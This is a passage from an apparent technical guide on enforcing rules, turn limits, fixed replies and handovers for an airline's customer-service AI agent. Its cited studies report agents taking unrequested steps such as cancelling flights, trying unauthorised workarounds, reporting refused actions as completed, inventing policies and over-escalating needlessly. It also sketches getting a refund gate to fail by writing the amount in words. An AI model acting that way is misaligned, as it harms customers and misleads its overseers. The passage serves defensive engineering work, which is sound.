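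The scoring makes the hard stop look worse than it would be for an airline. Many of the rules require the agent to make certain calls, so a run that ends early loses points for each required call it didn't reach. The lower scores therefore reflect unfinished work, not more forbidden actions. If three blocked refunds end the agent's run, the request is unfinished, but the airline hasn't paid those refunds.

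In the airline's loop, the graded response takes a few lines:

```
verdict = check(call, session, db)
if verdict is allow:
    result = run_tool(call)
else:
    blocked[verdict.code] = blocked[verdict.code] + 1
    if blocked[verdict.code] == 3: return stop_with(saved_work)
    result = verdict
```

The count is kept per rule, regardless of the arguments, so an agent can't reset it by trying a smaller amount. An immediate hard stop would be too harsh for most of these rules, because a customer who mistypes her booking number triggers the same "not found" refusal as someone looking for a stranger's booking, and she should get another try.

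### Rules about order

"Verify before refund" is one of the rules that depend on earlier steps. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with its own language for such rules. In simplified form, the airline's rule would look like this:

```
before( refund(booking = b),
        verify_customer() returned c,
        c is not an error and owner(b) = c )
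```

The agent may refund booking *b* only after it has called the verification tool and the tool has returned a customer who owns *b*. Without the ownership check, a customer could verify herself and then get a refund on somebody else's ticket.

Agent-C keeps a list of every call with its inputs and results. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the list and uses a logic solver to check whether the rules can still hold. If they can't, the call doesn't run. With an open model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the tool call and generate a different one. Commercial providers don't give it the access this requires, so it discards the reply and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message listing possible reasons.

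Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench:

| Model and domain | Runs that kept the rules, without → with | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |

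They also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29.4% of the retail attempts without Agent-C and in none with it.

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C refuses any call that would break its rules. They confirm that the software works, but they don't measure whether the rules are good enough. In one of the paper's examples, the agent may open an order once it has found the customer's account by email address. Anyone who knew that email address would satisfy the rule, and the run would still count as fully compliant.

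Most airlines would need only the stored value `verified_customer` for this, as long as the harness clears it when the login expires. A logic solver becomes useful when many rules interact, but it takes time. With the open model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, which also checks the history of a run, typically took under a millisecond to respond.

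Rules about the order of actions can also lead an agent to do something the customer never asked for. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the user asked for a step whose prerequisites weren't complete, and Qwen3.6-35B completed them itself before carrying out the step. The gate allowed every call because each one was in the right order. If an airline allows a refund only after a cancellation, and a customer asks whether she could get her money back for Friday's flight, the agent might cancel the flight to try the refund.

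A stricter gate, which also refused any step the user hadn't requested, removed these errors and raised success from 88% to 96%. But it relies on a model to work out what the user requested. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues reworded the users' messages, and the model's accuracy at identifying requests fell from 100% to about 98%. That small drop cut a gated agent's success rate from 100% to 78%, because one misread message could spoil a whole task. For a serious step like a cancellation, the airline would do better to have the customer press a button, which code can read without a model.

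### When the gate itself fails

A gate is a program, so it can crash, time out or receive input its author didn't expect. The harness must then either run the call unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If a gate raises an error, the harness records it and lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where nobody loses money. Agent-C fails closed. It runs a call only if the solver confirms that the rules can still hold, so the call doesn't run if the solver runs out of time.

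The refund ceiling should fail closed. If the gate fails open and the booking database stops responding for ten minutes, the agent can pay refunds of any size during that time. An attacker might also cause the failure. If the gate crashes when the amount is "four hundred and fifty" instead of a number, a customer can get past it by persuading the agent to write the amount in words. If the gate fails closed, a customer owed $20 can't get it from the agent until the database recovers, but staff can still pay her.

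The identity check should fail closed too, even for lookups, because the airline can't undo a disclosure. A gate that checks baggage prices could fail open, since the worst result is a lost fee. The harness should alert someone whenever a gate fails, whether it fails open or closed. Without an alert, a gate that crashes on every call and fails open looks the same as one that never finds anything to block.

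A working gate may also have no rule for the proposed call. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and a default decides if no rule applies. If the default is to deny, a new tool for issuing travel vouchers is blocked until somebody writes a rule that allows it. The airline's gate sets the same default in its first two lines.

Neither setting helps when the gate runs normally on wrong data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record that their gate relied on, for example by marking unfinished steps as done. The agent completed 98% of its projects with no corruption, 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and 41% with an average of 1.9. The airline's gate should therefore read the refund total from the booking system at the moment of the check, not from a copy made earlier in the conversation.

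### Stopping halfway through a transaction

A hard stop prevents the next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They tested their stops only with artificial tools, so there was nothing to undo.

In the airline's case, a run that ends between the cancellation and the refund leaves the customer with neither a flight nor her money. Either a cap or the gate can cause this. Suppose she asks to cancel a $450 ticket and get a refund, which this airline handles as a separate call. The cancellation passes but the refund fails the $200 check, so she has given up her seat for a refund that staff haven't approved.

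The best protection is to check the whole transaction before starting it. The airline can replace the two tools with a single "cancel and refund" tool that runs every check and gets any approval it needs before it cancels the booking and pays the refund. The harness should also check its step and time limits before the transaction starts, then let the transaction finish.

Even then, a server can crash or a payment can time out. What code should do next depends on how far the transaction got:

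| Where the run stopped | What may be wrong | What code should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cancellation | Nothing has changed | End the run |
| During the cancellation | The booking may or may not be cancelled | Read the booking, then continue from the matching row |
| Between cancellation and refund | No flight and no money | Pay the approved refund, or restore the booking if the seat is still free |
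| During the refund | The payment may or may not have gone out | Ask the payment system, using the refund's own number |
| After the refund | The customer hasn't heard | Send a fixed message |

A timed-out refund is the hardest case, because trying again may pay the customer twice and giving up may leave them with nothing. Programmers solve this by giving each refund a unique number before sending it. The payment system records these numbers, and if one arrives again, it returns the original result without paying again. The harness has to save the number before it makes the call. If it saves only the result, as the loop in the previous section does, a crash during the payment leaves no record that a refund was under way.

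Code must create this number and reuse it on a retry. If the model generates a new one each time, the payment system will treat every retry as a new refund.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why the model shouldn't judge whether a step still needs doing. They gave agents projects of 5 to 18 steps and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. Working from the conversation alone, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the ten-step projects without a mistake, and its most common error was repeating work. Adding an accurate checklist to every message raised this to only 55%. In one case, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then did it again. The share completed without a mistake was 98% with a gate that counted a step as finished only when it had a valid receipt.

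The same records make it safe to resume a stopped run, because a program or a staff member can see which steps have receipts and continue from the first step without one.

### What a gate cannot make happen

The airline can write a separate gate for each rule and let a call run only if every gate allows it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that gates can be combined this way for any mechanism that watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a rule. The paper also proves a limit on what such mechanisms can do.

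A mechanism that checks actions before they run can take into account what the program has done so far but not what it will do next. It can therefore enforce only rules that a program breaks at a definite moment. "No refund over $200 without approval" is one example, because the program breaks it when the money goes out. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning they require that nothing bad ever happens.

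Other rules, such as "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it", can't be shown to be broken while the agent is running, because the refund could still arrive later. Stopping the agent would only make the refund less likely. Elkoussy and Perez's system can check rules like this only after the run ends, when it can report a violation but no longer prevent it.

A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. Schneider points out that a mechanism can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, but the stricter rule may also block acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, the gate refuses every action, so the agent never breaks a rule but no customer gets a refund. A compliance rate therefore means little without the share of tasks completed.

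Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is. The airline could require every approved refund to go out within 24 hours. Code can then detect when the deadline is about to pass, but stopping the agent won't get the refund out on time, so something else has to pay the customer.

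In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that a monitor can enforce some rules that require a good outcome if it can suppress and insert actions as well as stop the program. For the airline, this means that code should look for approved refunds that the agent hasn't paid and pay them before the deadline. If a payment fails, for instance because the customer has closed her bank account, somebody at the airline has to contact her.

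## Turn limits and fixed replies in conversations with customers

Gates and step caps limit what the airline's agent can do, but they don't help a customer it keeps misunderstanding. She can type the same request five times while the agent stays within its step cap and takes no forbidden action. Designers of phone menus and scripted chatbots faced this problem long before language models. Their usual solution is to count the times the system fails to understand, change the question after each failure, and transfer the customer to a person after two or three.

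### Counting failures in scripted chatbots

A scripted chatbot compares each message with a list of requests it can handle. If nothing matches, the software registers a failure, so failures are easy to count. Three major platforms do this in slightly different ways, according to Google Cloud's *State handlers*, AWS's *Slots* and Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*. In the table, a slot is a piece of information the chatbot needs, such as a booking number.

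| Platform | What counts as a failure | Retries | After the last retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Dialogflow CX | The event `sys.no-match-default`, or `sys.no-match-1` to `sys.no-match-6` in order | Up to six different replies, if the builder writes them | The builder decides |
| Amazon Lex V2 | An answer that doesn't fit the slot | The builder sets a number and can vary the prompt | A failure response, then the next slot unless the builder chooses another step |
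| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The trigger `On Unknown Intent` | Two requests to rephrase | The `Escalate` topic, which transfers to a person |

Phone systems also count silences. Dialogflow CX has a matching series of events for them, starting with `sys.no-input-default`. *Configure Google Cloud Dialogflow ES intent behavior*, a manual from the call-centre software maker Genesys, describes the setup for an older version of Dialogflow. Builders set one event for the first silence, another for the second or third, and a final one that plays a message and hangs up.

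Only Copilot Studio transfers the customer by default, though Microsoft notes that agents in its Teams app have no default fallback topic. Genesys' *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX no match behavior* recommends setting a maximum number of retries, followed by a clear message and an exit or a transfer.

The defaults can also cause problems. If a Lex chatbot never gets a valid booking number and the builder hasn't set a next step, it moves on and asks for the next item. Dialogflow CX treats a message of more than 256 characters as a failure unless the builder handles long messages separately, so a customer who explains a problem in detail may use up a retry. In *How to set Max number of replies in lambda elicitSlot*, a thread on an AWS forum, a developer had set a maximum of two retries, but Lex kept asking the same question because the developer's own code was checking the answers, and such code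 overrides Lex's retry limit. The reply advised keeping a separate counter.

A language-model agent has no equivalent of "no match", because a model can write a reply to almost anything. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the fallback topic runs after Conversational boosting, a feature that generates answers from the company's documents. If that feature confidently answers the wrong question, the fallback does not start counting, even though the customer's question has gone unanswered.

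Asking the model to report its own failures doesn't solve this. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested nine agents on 2,620 conversations each and let them declare that they were giving up on a task. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 69.6%, but gave up in only 0.1% of the calls it made to finish a task. A counter that recorded a failure only when the model gave up would have missed nearly all its failures.

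Counting attempts works better when code can check each one. *Build a voice agent that won't go off script* (Campbell, 2026) describes a demo voice agent for a hotel reception whose code allows three attempts to find the caller's booking and then ends the identity check. The airline can count failed logins and unknown booking numbers the same way, but it needs other signals to detect misunderstandings.

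### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which it had recently opened to early users, after some long chats had gone badly wrong. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that the chatbot declared its love for the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose and told him that he was unhappily married. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022.

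Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse Bing's model. In *The new Bing & Edge*, an update for early users, it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. According to Microsoft, the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

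These figures suggest that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they don't show that the model became unreliable at turn six. Microsoft could set the cap well below the 15 questions at which it had seen trouble because most searches are short and a user can easily start another. A cap could do more harm to an airline customer who is halfway through a cancellation. The few customers still talking at turn five may also have the hardest problems, so a cap could cut off those who most need help.

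Microsoft began loosening the limit within days. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported an increase to six turns per session and 60 per day, with 100 a day planned. By June 2023, users could have 30 turns in a session.

Bing had also started using a stock reply that began "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Tom's Hardware found that Bing used it to answer "personal" questions, including "How are you?" The reply ended unwanted conversations but gave no reason or next step. It also wrongly stopped harmless exchanges such as greetings.

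### Long conversations with newer models

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but in tests from 2026 they still did worse as conversations went on. *SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as customer-service agents in six settings, including airline refunds. Each agent had to follow a company procedure while another model played the customer. In most settings, scores peaked around turn 5, when the agent had collected the details it needed, and fell by turn 15. In property services, they dropped from about 63 out of 100 to about 57 after turn 10. Easy conversations tend to finish early, so some of this decline may reflect harder cases.

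In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by making every conversation 50 turns long. They gave eleven models one instruction at the start, such as "use no pronouns", and checked every reply. Average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, lost up to 12%. The other ten were open-weight models, and the test included none of the strongest models now available.

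Compliance recovered when the user replaced the old instruction with a new one, even at turn 41, but then fell faster than it had at the start. The models could therefore follow an instruction late in a long conversation if it was recent. This result and the reminder tests by Zhu and Yuan described earlier favour repeating the airline's rules to the model over ending the conversation.

Customers may also change their minds during a conversation. One might ask about moving to Saturday's flight and then decide to keep Friday's. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on such changes, using 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and tool calls.

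| How the model received the task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| The same, plus two clarifying questions from the user | 51.0% |
| The same, plus a change the user proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| The same, plus a change the user proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

The 36-point drop between the first two rows probably overstates how much splitting a task hurts performance. On the database tasks, five of the eight models, from a small Gemma model to Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 42% and 43% when the task came in pieces. Models of such different strength would rarely score so similarly unless something in the split tasks or the scoring limited them all.

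The other rows are easier to compare because they all involve conversations. A rejected change lowered the score by about eight points, even though the task stayed the same. In a longer test with four models, four rejected changes lowered the score by about 21 points, and four rounds of clarification lowered it by about eight. Rejected proposals appeared in about 60% of the new errors. The airline can guard against this by showing the customer the flight and amount from the proposed tool call, with a button to confirm them, before the call runs.

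The size of the loss varies widely between models. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) had ten models answer questions from retrieved documents, much as an agent would look up a fare rule. When the question arrived in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. The gap between good and bad runs of the same question widened by 47%, though the good runs were almost as good as before. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points, whereas Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

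In *ToolTurns*, agents scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up request than on the opening one. GPT-OSS dropped the most, partly because it often ended its turn in the wrong format, so not all of the drop reflects worse reasoning.

An agent can also use up its steps when a user changes their mind. In Tack, Laban and Neville's *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), GPT-5.1 often exhausted its limit of 100 tool calls on programming tasks when the user's request changed partway through.

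None of these studies points to one safe number of turns for every agent. Turn counts are also a poor measure of progress. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that agents often gave reasonable replies at each turn but didn't keep to a coherent plan for resolving the complaint, and that longer conversations weren't necessarily closer to a resolution. The airline should therefore rely mainly on counting failures, with a turn cap as a backup for conversations that stall without an obvious failure.

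### What clearing the conversation fixes and costs

Bing's fresh start prevents the model from repeating its own earlier mistakes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in real users' conversations. A second model classified 14.3% of the replies as carrying over an error or an unwanted habit from an earlier reply. In one example, the user asked for a different method of analysis, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

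Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 errors they retested disappeared, which suggests that the content of the old replies, rather than the length of the conversation, caused them. The test didn't include a rerun with the original history, though, so it can't rule out that some errors would have disappeared on any second attempt.

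Clearing the whole conversation history is a crude solution. Only 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own, and replies were substantially worse without the history. In customer service, customers would also have to give their booking number and explain the problem again.

A better option was to keep the user's messages and reduce each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary. The model that judged the replies often rated the quality as equal to or better than with the full history. The airline could do the same and take important facts, such as the refunds already paid, from its own records instead of a summary.

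Limits have to carry over when a customer clears the conversation and starts again. If clearing it resets the failure count, a customer can go through three failures, start again and go through three more. If it resets the refund total, she can collect $200 in every session. The airline's gate prevents repeated refunds by reading the total from the booking system, but the failure count also needs to be stored in the customer's record.

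### The airline's three replies

The airline's sequence follows the scripted chatbots. All the details below are illustrative.

| Failure | What the customer reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| First | "I'm not sure which booking you mean. Could you send me the six-character code from your confirmation email?" | Picks a question that fits the failure and lets the agent continue |
| Second | "I still haven't understood. Which of these is closest?" Buttons: Change a flight, Cancel a flight, Refunds, Bags, Talk to a person | Reads the button, so no model has to interpret the answer |
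| Third | "I haven't been able to work out what you need, so I'm transferring you to a colleague, who can read this chat. I haven't changed your booking or paid a refund. The wait is about 6 minutes. You can also call us on 555-0100." | Ends the agent's run, fills in the facts from its records and transfers the chat |

The first reply suits a missing booking number, and other failures need their own questions. The model can write the first reply if the airline wants it to sound natural, since a poor question at this stage does little harm, but code should send the other two.

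Code can directly detect failures such as a booking number that matches nothing, an error from a tool, or a customer pressing a button marked "That's not what I meant". A separate model can label the rest, including replies like "no, the other flight". The model will sometimes mislabel a reply, so the rule for resetting the count is important.

Suppose the labelling model labels 60% of real misunderstandings, each independently of the others. A customer whom the agent never understands will take about nine turns on average to reach a count of three if every unlabelled turn resets the count to zero, and five if unlabelled turns leave it unchanged.

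The stricter count also transfers more people unnecessarily. If the labelling model wrongly marks 5% of good turns as failures and nothing ever resets the count, about 0.2% of six-turn conversations will reach three by mistake, but so will 7.5% of 20-turn conversations. It makes sense to reset the count when there is evidence of progress, such as a completed booking change or a customer who presses "Yes, that helped":

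```
on each customer message:
    chat.turns = chat.turns + 1
    if asks_for_person(message): return transfer("ASKED")
    if chat.turns > 25: return transfer("LONG_CHAT")
    if task_just_completed or pressed_yes(message):
        chat.failures = 0
    else if last_turn_failed(message):
        chat.failures = chat.failures + 1
        if chat.failures == 2: return CHOICES
        if chat.failures >= 3: return transfer("NOT_UNDERSTOOD")
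    return run_agent(message)
```

Rephrasing the request doesn't reset this count, as it would if the chatbot kept a separate count for each topic. If a customer wrote "my flight is messed up", then "I need to sort out Friday" and then "can someone fix my booking", a chatbot that counted by topic might record one failure under each of three topics and never reach the limit.

The code also transfers a customer as soon as she asks for a person, even if she hasn't failed three times. The 25-turn cap is a guess that the airline would have to replace with a figure based on its own conversations, using the same comparison of costs as for steps.

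### Writing the fixed reply

The third reply tells the customer what happened, what the agent did and didn't do, and what comes next. The middle part matters most when money is involved, and it has to change with the state of the booking:

| State of the booking | Sentence in the reply |
|---|---|
| No changes | "I haven't changed your booking or paid a refund." |
| Flight cancelled, refund not sent | "I've cancelled your Friday flight. Your $120 refund hasn't gone out yet." |
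| Flight cancelled, refund timed out | "I've cancelled your Friday flight. I can't yet see whether your $120 refund went through, so a colleague will check." |

Code can use the receipts it keeps for each action to choose the right fixed reply. The model might misreport what happened, like the agent in Zhang and colleagues' test that reported refused actions as completed. A model that has just misunderstood the customer three times is also a poor choice to explain what went wrong, and a model can't reply if its provider is down.

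A mistaken explanation may sound reasonable. Shi and colleagues found that as simulated customers became more hostile, agents followed the company's procedure less well, but the quality of their conversation hardly changed. A customer or someone skimming the transcript therefore couldn't rely on tone to notice the mistake.

Repeated apologies can annoy customers. If every retry opens with one, the customer reads three before she gets any help. The airline acknowledges the failure briefly in each reply, then asks a new question or offers a way out of the conversation.

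When a conversation reaches its limit, the agent can promise the customer a follow-up that never happens. In Campbell's hotel example, code ends the identity check after three attempts, then instructs the model to apologise and call a tool that asks a manager to follow up. If the model says that a manager will be in touch but doesn't call the tool, the guest will be left waiting because no manager has been told. Code should create the request first and send the message only if that succeeds.

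When someone creates a Lex chatbot in the AWS console, AWS automatically adds a catch-all response for questions the chatbot can't match. Rustagi, a software development manager at Amazon, shows how code behind that response can open a support ticket and then ask for an email address so that an operator can reply later.

The waiting time, "about 6 minutes", should come from the queue. The airline also needs a version for when nobody is working: "Our team is back at 8 a.m. I've saved your request as case 48213, and we'll email you tomorrow." If the ticket system is down as well, the reply should leave out the case number and give a phone number or an address to write to, because "Something went wrong" on its own gives the customer no way to get help.

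Fixed text has drawbacks. A customer whose father has died may find a row of buttons cold. The airline also needs a translation for every language its agent uses, so that a conversation in Spanish doesn't end with a paragraph in English. Any mistake in the text will appear every time the text is sent.

### Who answers for a wrong reply

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned such a mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

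Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it described as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

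A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but an airline would be unwise to rely on the argument that failed. A person may have written the chatbot's incorrect answer in advance, although people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. An airline should therefore have someone check its fixed replies against its fare rules whenever those rules change.

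Current agents still invent policies. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents that talk to customers and found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations. Common violations included making up a policy and changing a customer's records without permission. The rate varied between systems, partly because an agent that stalls early has fewer chances to break a rule.

### Limits required by law or set by the company

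An airline can choose its own turn cap and closing messages, but some operators must meet legal requirements. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. It became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and took effect in January 2026.

California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). The protocol must include a notice that refers users to crisis services if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

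If the operator knows a user is a minor, the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* also requires a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Code is well suited to giving the three-hour notice, since a model can't reliably tell how much time has passed. The program should store the time with the user's account, so that opening a new chat doesn't restart the clock.

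The crisis notice is harder because the system has to recognise when a user is expressing suicidal thoughts, often indirectly. A model can detect this, but code should send the notice so that the phone number is always correct. An unnecessary referral does far less harm than a missed one, so the operator should accept many false alarms. Sending the notice from code also makes referrals easy to count, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year.

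Users can keep chatting after a break reminder. In October 2025, Character.AI, which runs a popular service for talking to fictional characters, announced a stricter measure. Users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25, and until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that allowance. Enforcing such a limit requires knowing users' ages as well as timing their chats, and the company said it would introduce new age checks.

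SB 243 excludes chatbots that only provide customer service, as did an early draft published by LegiPlex, so the law does not cover the airline's agent. Customers may still write about suicide, perhaps while rearranging travel after a death. The airline can then send them a fixed crisis referral and transfer the conversation to a person without waiting for three failures.

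## Handing over to a person

The airline's agent transfers a customer after three failed attempts to understand her, but some conversations need a person for other reasons. The agent can understand a request and still be likely to handle it wrongly, or be unable to finish because the payment system is down. Handing over every doubtful case would use up the staff time the agent is meant to save, so the airline has to decide which cases are worth a person's time.

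### When a handover is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, reduce this decision to two costs. A handover costs *H*, for the person's time. If the agent acts and gets it wrong, the error costs *E*. If it acts and gets it right, there is no cost. When the agent has a probability *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, so handing over is cheaper when

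*H* < (1 − *p*) × *E*

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *H*/*E*

Suppose a handover costs the airline $6 and an error costs $60. The threshold for acting is then a 90% chance of being right (1 − 6/60). At 80%, acting would cost $12 on average, so the agent should hand over. At 95%, it would cost $3, so the agent should act.

The threshold depends on the request, because errors differ in cost. These figures are also illustrative:

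| Request | Chance the agent is right | Cost of an error | Threshold | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about baggage | 90% | $20 | 70% | Agent |
| Change to a single ticket | 93% | $60 | 90% | Agent |
| Refund under an unusual fare rule | 85% | $60 | 90% | Person |
| Cancellation of a group booking | 97% | $600 | 99% | Person |

The agent is more reliable on group cancellations than on anything else in the table, but a person should still handle them.

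The formula assumes that the person always gets it right. If staff also make a $60 error in 2% of cases, a handover costs $7.20 and the threshold drops slightly, to 88%. A wrong value for *p* can raise costs more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. An agent that overestimates its chances by 15 percentage points will act whenever its true chance is above 75%. At 76%, acting costs $14.40 on average, more than twice the original $6 price of a handover.

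### Leaving the decision to the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight models make this decision, using records of real human decisions. In one task, the model predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel. The researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was for guests like this one, and asked it to either act on its prediction or escalate to a person. By varying the stated accuracy, they could estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

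The thresholds ran from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was at 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line was still above one half at 100% accuracy, so these models would escalate most cases even if they were always right. With the airline's costs, GPT-5-mini would usually act at 60% accuracy, where the average error cost is $24. Llama would spend $6 to avoid an expected loss of a few cents.

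The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, they inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Confidence was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

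Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. The researchers told two of them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%, and counted how often they made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

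Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that read the accuracy from the prompt, worked out the expected cost and compared the two options. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including on film recommendations it had not trained on. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its answers used an invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, that share fell to between 48% and 68%.

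So the training taught the model to do a subtraction and a comparison, which code can do in one line, but not to estimate *p*. The airline would do better to measure how often its agent is right on each kind of request, store the results in a table and let code apply the threshold. The tasks in this test were yes-or-no predictions with known costs. The models were not the strongest now available, so current models may have better thresholds, but an airline would still have to measure them.

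The airline can't measure *p* unless someone checks whether the agent's answers were right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system that overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question can stop sending those questions to experts, and so stop getting the answers that would correct the mistake. The paper's method uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the lower end of a confidence interval, so that a kind of question with few checked answers goes to a person until there is enough evidence. The airline can do the same, and also have staff review a random sample of the conversations that the agent finished alone.

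### Agents that carry on when they are stuck

An agent working through a task could hand over at any step, whereas a prediction involves only one decision. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hand over when they can't finish. They built ImpasseBench by taking 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and breaking the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

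When only outside help could restore progress, agents gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, on average within eight steps. Yet they used up their budget in 33.5% of runs. Some agents also tried unauthorised ways around the fault, always after they had seen enough evidence to stop. Agents could have ended the run at any time and reported that the work was unverified.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it. In matched runs, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of tool calls after the evidence was clear fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Unauthorised workarounds also became rarer. They added the tool and the instructions at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects.

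The size of the gain depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 went from using up its budget in most runs to doing so in a minority. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool to file a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. For this model, the researchers wrote a monitor, a set of fixed rules that checked the tool results for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change permissions. When such a pattern appeared, the harness reminded the model to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket.

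The monitor was tested on 102 new tasks. When the agent escalated, a script repaired the fault and the agent continued, so a good handover could lead to a finished task. The monitor raised the share of runs that escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%, and success after the repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. It made almost no difference to tasks with no fault.

Even with the monitor, more than half of the runs didn't escalate, because the monitor only advised the model. An airline's code can make the transfer itself when the payment system has refused three attempts and its status page shows an outage, since that situation doesn't require the model's judgment.

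An escalation tool can also make agents give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent escalated without producing any fix, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The airline can avoid this by having code retry temporary errors before passing them to the model.

### Handovers at Alibaba

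The best evidence on how customers' annoyance affects handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled a small set of standard requests. Software monitored those chats and passed them to the worker when it detected a request beyond the agent's abilities or a frustrated customer. Workers could also step in themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

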